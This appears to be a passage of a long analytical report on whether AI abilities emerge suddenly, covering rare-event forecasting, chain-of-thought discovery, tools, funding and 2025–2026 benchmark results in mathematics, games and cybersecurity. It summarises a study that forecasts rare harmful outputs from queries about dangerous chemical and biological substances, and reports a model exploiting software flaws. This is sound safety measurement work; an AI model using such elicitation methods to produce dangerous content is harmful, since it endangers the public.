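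A simple explanation may not always exist. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who traced the computations inside a large language model and found "massive complexity" even in relatively simple contexts. Apparently, only an overwhelmingly large diagram of causes and effects could describe the mechanisms faithfully, which is nearly the opposite of an explanation based on five frequencies on a circle. This complexity could mean that large models solve many tasks with huge collections of special-purpose parts, or that the tools for finding simpler descriptions are still too crude.

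## Whether wider public use itself produces new abilities

Wider public use does not change a finished model's parameters, so it could lead to new abilities only by other routes. More use gives rare events more chances to happen and people more opportunities to find things the developer missed. People also build tools around the model, and their money helps pay for the next one.

### Rare events and a billion queries

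Suppose a model has probability *p* of doing something each time somebody sends it a query. As with pass@k, the chance that it happens at least once in N independent queries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^N

Here N is the total number of queries from all users, rather than the number of attempts at one problem. The table shows the result for an event with a one-in-a-million probability.

| Queries | Chance of at least one case | Expected number of cases |
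|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 1 billion | practically 100% | 1,000 |

If a model does something once in every million queries, a developer who tests it on 1,000 queries will almost certainly conclude that it never does, but the public will see it about a thousand times in every billion queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong, et al., 2025) reports that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day.

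Whether a thousand cases amount to an ability depends on what the chatbot produces. If it is a correct answer to a very hard question, each user still has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting it, and most users couldn't tell it from the wrong answers. But if it is a working recipe for a poison, one case may be enough to do serious harm. The number of tries therefore matters much more for safety than for usefulness.

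Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to forecast such events from small tests. Their method relied on some queries being much riskier than others. For example, suppose one query in 10,000 has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer and the rest have none, so the average risk is again one in a million. About one in ten tests of 1,000 queries would include such a query, but its single answer would still be harmless 99 percent of the time. The researchers therefore estimated each query's probability of producing the behaviour, either by sampling many answers or by reading the model's probabilities for particular words.

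They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries. If Q(n) is the probability for the riskiest query in n, their method amounts to assuming that

Q(n) = exp(−k / n^s)

where k and s are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. Hu and colleagues used a formula of the same shape to predict a larger model's success rate, with the number of parameters in place of the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the behaviour and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The formula then predicts about 1 in 180 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1 in 50 for the riskiest in 100,000.

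To test this, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries asking for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then ran them on several versions of Claude. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all sample sizes, 72 percent of forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that extrapolated from average queries.

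Even with an error as large as a factor of ten, such a forecast can still separate a risk of one in a thousand from one in a billion. These forecasts are good evidence that some behaviours that first appear in mass use were already in the model, where a developer could have measured them. They are weaker evidence about use on the scale of ChatGPT, because the largest deployments in the experiments had at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Most of the misuse forecasts also concerned the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which is only a rough stand-in for useful instructions. The method assumes that the public sends the same kinds of query as the testers, but people who want something from a model tend to change their approach until it works.

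### What users found that developers had missed

McKenzie describes emergent properties as properties of systems with many interacting parts. A billion separate conversations are not such a system because none affects the others, but the people having them do interact and can show each other what worked.

The best-documented case is step-by-step prompting, which researchers later called chain of thought. Gwern, in *NN Inner Monologue*, traces it to July 2020, when early users were experimenting with GPT-3 through OpenAI's service for developers or the game *AI Dungeon*. GPT-3 failed at most multiplication, as OpenAI had reported, but these users could get it to solve such problems by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the steps. Gwern stresses that nobody predicted this and that users found it by experimenting after the model's release. He suspects that GPT-3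 didn't work through the steps by default because people rarely show their working in ordinary text, so a model trained to continue such text tries to answer at once.

The post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, for example, describes an attempt to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The author first asked the model how to do this in two steps. It explained the first step badly but recovered after more prompting. The author then ran two copies of the model, one to pick out the next number and one to keep the running total. This worked on a short example after two retries, though GPT-3 still had trouble adding large numbers.

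It's unclear how much of this ability was GPT-3's own. A reader who pasted in the same opening question got a useless reply, and the author answered that the reader had probably given up too soon. Another commenter worried that people would be most impressed by examples where a human had done much of the work in the prompt. The author had broken the task into parts and passed the results between them, so the model did less than the finished sum suggests. The multiplication dialogues are better evidence, at least where the user supplied only the format and the model did the arithmetic.

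In the blog post *GPT-3* (2020), another early user ran four slightly different prompts five times each to get openings for stories, and reported that small changes in a prompt can radically change the quality of the output. This user argues that when GPT-3 fails at a task, it "only proves that your prompt didn't work".

Matuschak points out in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the academic paper that made chain of thought famous came out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. For most of that time, a publicly available model could do much more than the research literature described. Matuschak takes this to suggest that developers may be unable to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before they release it. This is strong evidence that outside users can discover unforeseen abilities, but this ability was new only to the people who discovered it, since GPT-3's parameters hadn't changed.

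The gamers' discovery is much weaker evidence that the number of users matters. Their community of enthusiasts was tiny compared with the public that uses chatbots today, when ChatGPT alone has over a billion weekly users. Gwern also recounts that the volunteer research group EleutherAI and several academic groups later rediscovered the technique. Asking a model to show its working is an obvious thing to try on a mathematics problem, so researchers would probably have found the technique without the gamers, just later. A large public is more likely to make a difference where an ability is obscure or where only people in a particular trade would think to ask for it.

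The journalist Alex Reisner gives users more credit. He summarises his 2026 article in *The Atlantic* as showing that the AI industry's reasoning models merely copy a trick invented by gamers on the message board 4chan. The gamers deserve credit for the idea, but "merely copy" leaves out most of the later progress. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with "Wait" suggests that reinforcement learning taught models when to check their work, which no user's prompt had done.

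### Tools and workflows added after release

Users and outside companies also connect models to other software. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such additions by their compute-equivalent gain. A web browser, for example, has a gain of 5 if adding it improves a model's performance as much as using five times the training computation would. The table gives some of the paper's estimates.

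| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent program in which copies of the model divide up a task (LATS) | More than 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times |
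| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A separate checker that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

The first three additions don't change the model's parameters, so anyone with access to the model can use them. Toolformer requires further training, which only the developer or someone with an open-weight model can do freely. With its tools, the 6.7-billion-parameter Toolformer beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several tests.

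Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers rather than running experiments, and say they are not very confident in any single estimate. The gains are also narrower than those from a larger training run. A calculator helps with sums but not with translation, whereas more pretraining tends to help with both. The estimates describe models from 2023 or earlier, and today's chatbots already include several of these additions, so users can't expect to get the same gains again.

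A more recent estimate suggests how much one of these additions, written reasoning, contributes. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists 2026 work by Woodruff and colleagues that puts the 50 percent time horizon of frontier models at three minutes when they can't write out a chain of thought. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which could reason in writing and use tools, was 12 hours. The two figures may rest on quite different problems, so their ratio of 240 shouldn't be treated as a measurement. But even a much smaller ratio would mean that leading models owe a large part of their ability on long tasks to the reasoning and tool use that come before the answer.

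Tools alone are often not enough. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had been available for nine months before he relied on it daily. He had to correct it too often until November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and the tool began to get most of his everyday problems right. OpenAI's new models had a similar effect on its programming tool that month. A year later, he gave two newer Claude models access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located a mysterious beep to within about 40 centimetres. No model could have done that without the microphones, but Willison says the newer models can solve a problem once they have a goal and the right tools.

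These are one programmer's experiences, and they don't always separate the effect of a new model from the effect of a new request. In August, two models built Willison games that were dull to play. Later he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make a different game "a LOT more fun", and after 12 hours of testing and adjusting its own work, it succeeded. Willison concludes that Opus 5.5 was the first model he had used that seemed to understand fun. He may be right, but his account doesn't compare the models on the same game with the same instruction, so part of the improvement could have come from asking for more fun.

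There is strong evidence that tools extend what a fixed model can do, but the development of tools is less closely tied to the number of users. Although a large public attracts people who build tools, Anthropic made Claude Code itself, and the researchers who developed the techniques in the table didn't need a mass market.

### Money and data for the next model

Public use can also change later models. The simplest way is through money, since customers pay for chips and the prospect of more customers persuades others to lend. In October 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #192* that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public and had obtained a new $63 billion debt deal for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

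Mowshowitz also mentions that Anthropic's growth picked up again after the release of Opus 5.5. Better models attract users, and users' payments fund better models, so a graph on which both rise together can't show how much each contributes. The financial link is still about as certain as anything in this debate, because training costs money and most of these companies must raise it somewhere. The money pays for the growth of the models, so whether it leads to qualitatively new abilities depends on whether that growth does.

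The case that data from users produces new abilities is weaker. A company can learn from public conversations what people want and where its model fails, and Jones and colleagues suggest building safety tests from past queries. Developers can also train models on what users discover. Gwern reports that by 2023 developers commonly trained models on written-out reasoning, with large gains in ability. In Davidson and colleagues' comparison, training on data about what people want, which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, improved instruction-following more than a 3,900-fold increase in computation would, though it brought no gain on many other language tests. But a company can hire people to write examples and rate answers, so this result doesn't show that it needs millions of users.

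Money matters here partly because it affects how abilities spread between developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the falling cost of training. For example, training an image classifier to the same accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The price performance of AI chips had been doubling about every two years, and the computation needed for this kind of task was halving every nine months as algorithms improved. Together, those rates halve the cost about every six and a half months. Over four years that is roughly a 160-fold drop, close to the 200-fold drop in the example.

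Cheaper training has two effects. Suppose an ability costs $100 million to train and costs then fall to a tenth. A company with $10 million can now train a model with that ability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A company that still spends $100 million gets a model that would previously have cost $1 billion, which they call the performance effect. Smaller developers therefore gain abilities the leaders already had, but the leaders also improve and usually reach new abilities first.

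"Access" here means being able to train a model, not just chat with one. The public can also get an ability through a product, or through a model whose parameters the developer has released. Neither the access effect nor the performance effect depends on public use, since both come from better chips and algorithms. Public use adds to the performance effect if the leaders spend their revenue on larger training runs. Pilz and colleagues observe that the largest investors have increased their spending much faster than others. They also note that a popular product can give its maker advantages, such as economies of scale, even after rivals catch up technically.

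In a research brief, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) says it expects the leaders' advantage to shrink. It argues that each extra dollar spent on training buys less improvement than the last, so "meek" models trained with modest resources will approach the performance of the best. Pilz and colleagues think something similar could happen on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them now is pointless.

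The simple scaling law gives the MIT argument some support. If α is 0.05, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's computation has about 1.26 times as much removable loss. When the leader's removable loss is 0.40, the follower's is about 0.50. If both increase their computation at the same rate until the leader's removable loss falls to 0.20, the follower's will be about 0.25, and the gap will have halved. But a smaller gap in loss needn't mean a smaller gap in abilities, because abilities may still appear abruptly, as Pilz and colleagues point out. On hard tasks with no apparent ceiling, a leader with slightly lower loss could therefore have an ability that its followers lack.

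### ChatGPT and the moment people noticed

The main objection to crediting public use with new abilities is that wider access only lets more people see abilities the model already has. The usual example is ChatGPT, which launched in November 2022 with a model from the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI had been offering closely related models to developers for months, though the launch seemed to many people like a sudden leap in what computers could do. Earlier that year, Kojima and colleagues had published their results from prompting InstructGPT to reason step by step.

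ChatGPT differed from earlier models because OpenAI had trained it for conversation, but the biggest change for most people was a free web page where they could type a question without writing a program or knowing how to phrase a prompt. They were surprised mainly because they had not used the earlier models, so their surprise is weak evidence of how abruptly the technology had improved.

The objection is convincing if a "new ability" must appear suddenly in the model or be new to it, but less so if the ability only has to be newly useful to someone. A student who couldn't program gained something in November 2022 that she hadn't had in October, even if a developer had been using nearly the same model since spring.

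Experienced users also take time to notice what a model can do. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, and Willison recalls that he and many others tried out the new programming tools over the December holidays and were ready to use them for real work by January. When he wrote that month about coding models crossing an invisible line, the model he was describing had been available for more than five weeks.

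## The record on the hardest tasks in 2025 and 2026

People can take weeks to notice what a new model can do, so dated test results show more reliably when it gained an ability. Between July 2025 and September 2026, models went from failing almost all of a set of research-level mathematics problems to solving almost all of them. They improved even faster on a test of unfamiliar games. These gains came from growth of the models, including their later training and the software around them. Wider public use did not obviously contribute.

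### Mathematics problems with known answers

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems. Most contributors were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who spent a few weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question whose answer a program can check. The best model at the time scored about 5 percent. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch then declared the tier saturated because models had solved every problem in it at least once.

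Epoch published several of the scores in between in its newsletter. *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the score for GPT-5 Pro, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives GPT-5.2 Pro's, and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's.

| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
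| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

Progress was fast, but it came in several steps. The largest, from 38 to 83 percent, is hard to interpret because Epoch AI changed the test in between. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 review addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven. If the errors had made all 19 impossible to get right, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of 29 sound problems, or 62 percent, and the step to 83 percent was much smaller than it looks. Some errors were probably less serious, so the right figure lies between 38 and 62 percent.

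OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. The scores show no sign that this access gave its models an unfair advantage. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it couldn't, and GPT-5.2 Pro had a similar gap. Claude Fable 5 also scored above 90 percent, and its maker, Anthropic, has no such access.

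Most people who wrote down a forecast expected slower progress. When FrontierMath appeared in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might not solve its hardest problems for several years, and Tier 4 is harder still. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades, but it solved the last remaining one after 14 months. In May 2026, traders in a small play-money market on Manifold, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31*, gave a 4 percent chance that the best score would reach 90 percent by the end of the year.

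A simple extrapolation would have done better. Between the launch and GPT-5.4 Pro, about eight months later, the log-odds of success rose from −2.9 to −0.5. Continuing at that rate for another nine months gives a success rate of about 90 percent by December. This method is easy to pick in hindsight, and in May it would have meant relying on a trend drawn from a handful of points. Still, the scores contained information about future progress that most forecasters underused.

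Tier 4 answers have little direct use, since each problem's writer already knows the answer, but the solutions may be more useful for understanding how the models work. According to QbitAI, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. This hints at a new method, but only on one problem.

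### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize, puts a model into simple turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, who can solve all the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 percent. The Indian Express reported the following month that the leading systems could not master any of the games. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 percent, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent.

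Models play through a program called a harness. ARC Prize compares companies' models on equal terms with its Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra scored 99.9 percent with this harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, because the scores come from different harnesses. TNW admits that it made the same comparison in its launch coverage.

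Poor memory had held back earlier models too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score tripled once it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running agents, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with its harness, though this is the developer's figure for its own product. If the figure is right, an earlier model already had nearly all the abilities the test measures, and much of the leap to 99.9 percent came from better elicitation. Elicitation of this kind can't explain the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent, because every model in that comparison had to rely on its own notes.

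This is the year's best evidence for a sudden change over time. The whole rise took less than six months, and ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The scores are tied to release dates, so they cannot show whether the change was equally sudden relative to computation.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Before the launch, the test's makers had expected that even a model that solved a game might need far more actions than a person. ARC Prize now describes an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as people once it has worked out how a game works. This could help explain the steep rise in scores, because a modest improvement at working out rules would take a model from failing a game to playing it efficiently.

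Playing these games isn't very useful in itself. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. It does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence.

### Problems nobody had solved

A solution to an open mathematics problem is useful to mathematicians straight away, and a model can't have memorised it. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's famous unit-distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said it had come from work with Claude Fable 5.

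On 1 August, OpenAI published Astra's results on ten more problems. According to Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack*, Astra produced the mathematical arguments, and researchers then used it to help write the papers and translate the proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean check catches gaps in a proof, but not mistakes in how somebody stated the original problem. Zvi Mowshowitz gives a similar warning in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, though he thought the results looked good so far.

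On 8 September, OpenAI said that an unreleased model, stronger than Astra, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down, and OpenAI says it has found a case where they do. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To “Millennium Prize Math Problem” In Just 88 Hours* (2026) reports that as many as 10,000 copies of the model worked for 88 hours while researchers passed ideas between teams. OpenAI released a Lean proof so that outsiders could check it. Even if the proof stands, the human help and the amount of computation make it weak evidence of what a model can do alone.

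In a 2026 lecture, Tao complained that people announce AI's successes but not its failures, and often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, designed a test to avoid most of these problems. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, picked 68 open conjectures, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if solved. The researchers fixed a Lean statement of each conjecture in advance. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 budget and no human help. Astra resolved two, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

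Astra's two successes were not luck, although a lead of two to nil would normally be too small to mean much. Counting later attempts, Astra resolved one of the conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four. It also resolved three more conjectures in some of its attempts, which often had larger budgets. It failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others, so its average success rate on those is probably below 2 percent.

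One of the three further conjectures dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is slightly smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

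Chatbots solved some open problems only once somebody thought to ask them. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem from another of its collections. Epoch then found that three other models could solve it at least some of the time. Mowshowitz's post also reports that Sol and Fable have since reproduced one of Astra's ten August results in their ordinary chat interfaces. The people who asked them knew by then that a proof existed, which helps considerably in deciding what to try. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, all five models had the same questions and only Astra succeeded, so at least part of its ability seems to be new.

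Experts have also refereed AI solutions to problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. First Proof (2026) gave ten such problems to five systems in October. Astra on its own got seven right for $36, while ProofCouncil, a harness that runs on Astra, got nine right for $1,888. Both scores were two higher than in the previous round. The gain looks steady, and this level of performance could already be useful to a working mathematician, although the referees found that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

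OpenAI had expected these discoveries to take longer. Its post *AI progress and recommendations* predicted "very small discoveries" for 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, though it warned that it could be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the AI solutions to the unit-distance conjecture and two other well-known Erdős problems as a watershed. The results are strong evidence of unforeseen progress, which fits Pachocki's account of the model with a loss of about 0.76. Without success rates for earlier models, they are weaker evidence of a sudden change.

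### Finding flaws in software

Cybersecurity scores also rose quickly in 2026, although these figures come from OpenAI's own tests. On ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 percent and, less than two months later, Astra scored 100 percent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9 percent of these tasks in one attempt and 68.7 percent within four, while Astra solved 88.0 and 99.2 percent, respectively.

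The results for four attempts suggest that Astra was more reliable than Sol and could also solve tasks that Sol could not. Sol failed on nearly a third of the tasks after four tries, and Astra solved almost all of them. Sol might have solved some of those tasks with more tries, as base models did in the experiments by Yue and colleagues when they had hundreds of attempts.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws in the engine of Google's browser. OpenAI restricts such abilities to a small group of vetted users, and the version it sells to the public refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

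### How a steady index can hide steep scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It began to rise faster in 2024 but has grown fairly steadily since then. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch puts the growth since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference could reflect a slight acceleration or the different ways of calculating the index.

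An index can rise steadily while scores on a single test shoot up. Suppose the chance of success on a test is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)/s))

where a is the model's ability in index points, d is the difficulty of the test and s sets how gradually success rises with ability. Going from 5 to 95 percent moves the log-odds from −2.94 to +2.94, which takes 5.9 × s points. With s = 2.5, that is about 15 points, or one year's growth.

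If ability were another 15 points lower, the chance of success would be about 1 in 7,600, and a test of 50 problems would almost certainly record no successes. A year after reaching 95 percent, the models would fail about once in 7,600 attempts. The test would therefore show nearly all the progress in a single year, even though ability had risen at the same speed in all three years.

This calculation shows that scores can rise steeply without a jump in general ability, but it doesn't rule out a jump. Someone who chooses s after seeing the results can fit almost any rise. Models may also have improved faster at mathematics than the index suggests, for instance because companies concentrated their later training on it. A fair test would estimate s from early scores and use it to predict later ones, much as Ruan and colleagues did with weaker models.

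### One programmer's three turning points

Willison counts three turning points in the year to November 2026. The first was the improvement in programming tools in November 2025. The second was Claude Fable 5, which he first used in June and considers the first model to need only a goal and the right tools. When he asked Fable to help fix a display glitch in a web browser, it also set up its own way of taking screenshots and a small server to record what was happening. The third, in September and October, was a rapid improvement in 3D modelling and game design.

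By his account, he reassured an audience in September that designing a fun game still seemed to be something only humans could do. He changed his mind in October, after Opus 5.5 had improved one of his own games. This is modest evidence that the ability was "unforeseen", since he follows these models more closely than almost anyone.

The account is much weaker evidence of sudden change. Willison chose the turning points afterwards, for a talk built around them, and each marks when a model became good enough for something he wanted to do. He can't decide whether Fable 5.2, the latest model he describes, is a fourth turning point or just another improvement, although he is getting a lot done with it.

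A steady rise in ability could produce this experience. Suppose everyday programming, open-ended problem-solving and game design become practical at ability levels five points apart. Models that gain 15 points a year would pass a new level every four months. Someone who tried each new model on all three tasks would notice three separate leaps.

### Where models improved more slowly

OpenAI also measures how well its agents do on real assignments from its researchers, where progress has been slower. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. These rates are much lower than one would expect from METR's time horizons of 12 hours or more.

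Success varies widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, 35 percent of assignments to launch one, and 25 percent of assignments to write code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

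The trend over time is less certain than these differences. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents. The figures exaggerate the improvement if researchers learned to hand over only suitable work, and understate it if they gave better agents harder work.

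The same formula shows how different this progress is from the rise in benchmark scores. The table lists the value of s that each result would require if ability had grown by 15 points a year throughout. The last column shows how long a rise from 5 to 95 percent would take at that value.

| Task | Change in success rate or score | Period | Implied s | Time from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% to 62.7% | 6 months | 1.3 | 6 months |
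| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% to 97.6% | 14 months | 2.6 | 1 year |
| OpenAI research tasks, 4–8 hours | 13% to 35% | 7 months | 6.8 | 2.7 years |
| OpenAI research tasks, 2–4 hours | 23% to 46% | 7 months | 8.3 | 3.3 years |

These values are rough, but the gap between the benchmarks and the research tasks is large. A benchmark often contains problems of similar difficulty that rely on similar skills, so models start solving many of them at about the same time. Research tasks range from reading a graph to repairing a complicated system, and models master them one kind at a time. People who use a chatbot for varied work may therefore see gradual improvement in the same months in which models go from failing nearly all of a benchmark to solving most of it.

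Performance on office work also lags behind mathematics. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic professional tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate multi-step workflows. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, at less than a third of the cost, and a gain of 6.2 points on the company's own test of long professional projects. By these figures, the newest model is cheaper and moderately better at such work, but shows no leap in ability.

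Models can also fail at things most people find trivial. The Indian Express reports that software engineer Anuradha Weeraman told several chatbots he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They advised him to walk. Months earlier, Google's and OpenAI's systems had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this mix of exceptional ability and basic mistakes. He contrasts models with people, whose abilities tend to develop together from birth to adulthood.

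OpenAI's researchers see a similar unevenness in their own field. Infobae reports that those working on later training and safety monitoring said the central ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra all came from people. Some pretraining researchers said they developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

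## What to expect of publicly available systems in the coming years

The four positions explain many of the same past results, so they are easier to tell apart by their predictions. These predictions are about the growth of the models, but what the public can use also depends on what companies release, what governments allow and what people can afford.

### What each position predicts

People who think larger models gain unforeseeable abilities should expect surprises by 2029 on tasks where today's models fail completely. Pachocki expects some when OpenAI's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't name any. Testing this view would require fixing a list of tasks now, showing that current models fail on them in thousands of attempts, and collecting forecasts of when models will succeed. The view would be hard to defend if the loss fell into that range and models still failed at everything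 on the list, or if they succeeded only when forecasters expected them to.

The FrontierMath Erdős test already provides part of such a list, because GPT-6 Astra failed in all 172 attempts on 56 of the test's conjectures. About three attempts per conjecture is far too few to show that the model's success rate is zero, but at $300 per attempt, 1,000 attempts at a single conjecture would cost $300,000.

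Those who think the jumps come from scoring should expect many such rare successes. In their view, most of the tasks that chatbots newly manage in 2028 will be ones that a 2026 model already gets right occasionally. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts and the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 15 points a year. If the success rate rises with the index as steeply as it did on FrontierMath Tier 4, later models will reach 50 percent in about 14 months. If it rises as slowly as it did on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks, they will need nearly four years. A hard task that a 2028 model did reliably, but that no 2026 model managed in 100,000 attempts, would count against this view.

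The view that pretraining already supplies most abilities is easier to test, because anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model. If the view is right, a base model from 2026 should do far better in 2028, after two more years of progress in prompting, tools and post-training. If the best methods of 2028 still leave it far behind that year's new models on hard tasks, newer pretraining must have added something. Testers would have to avoid training the old model on a newer model's answers, since that would add abilities that didn't come from the old model's own pretraining.

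The dispute about long tasks gives the most precise predictions. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 percent time horizon of 4 hours in spring 2026. The table projects this horizon to the end of 2028 using two doubling times, the seven months in METR's original study and the four months that several recent estimates suggest. The second row uses Ord's assumption of a constant risk of failure. The third divides the 80 percent horizon by 40, roughly the larger of the gaps Naam found between benchmarks and ordinary work inside AI companies.

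| | Spring 2026 | End of 2028, doubling every 7 months | End of 2028, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on tasks like METR's | 4 hours | 95 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 99% horizon on the same tasks | 11 minutes | 4 hours | 46 hours |
| 80% horizon on ordinary company work | 6 minutes | 2.4 hours | 26 hours |

Sceptics who think errors will keep piling up should expect the horizon in the second row to stay short. A public system that finished week-long jobs without supervision 99 times out of 100 would prove them wrong. The opposing view would be hard to defend if the 80 percent horizon were still below a 40-hour working week at the end of 2028, because even the slower trend passes that point early that year. Both views could be partly right for a long time, since a model that usually finishes a month's work could still be too unreliable to work unsupervised for a day.

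### What exists and what the public can use

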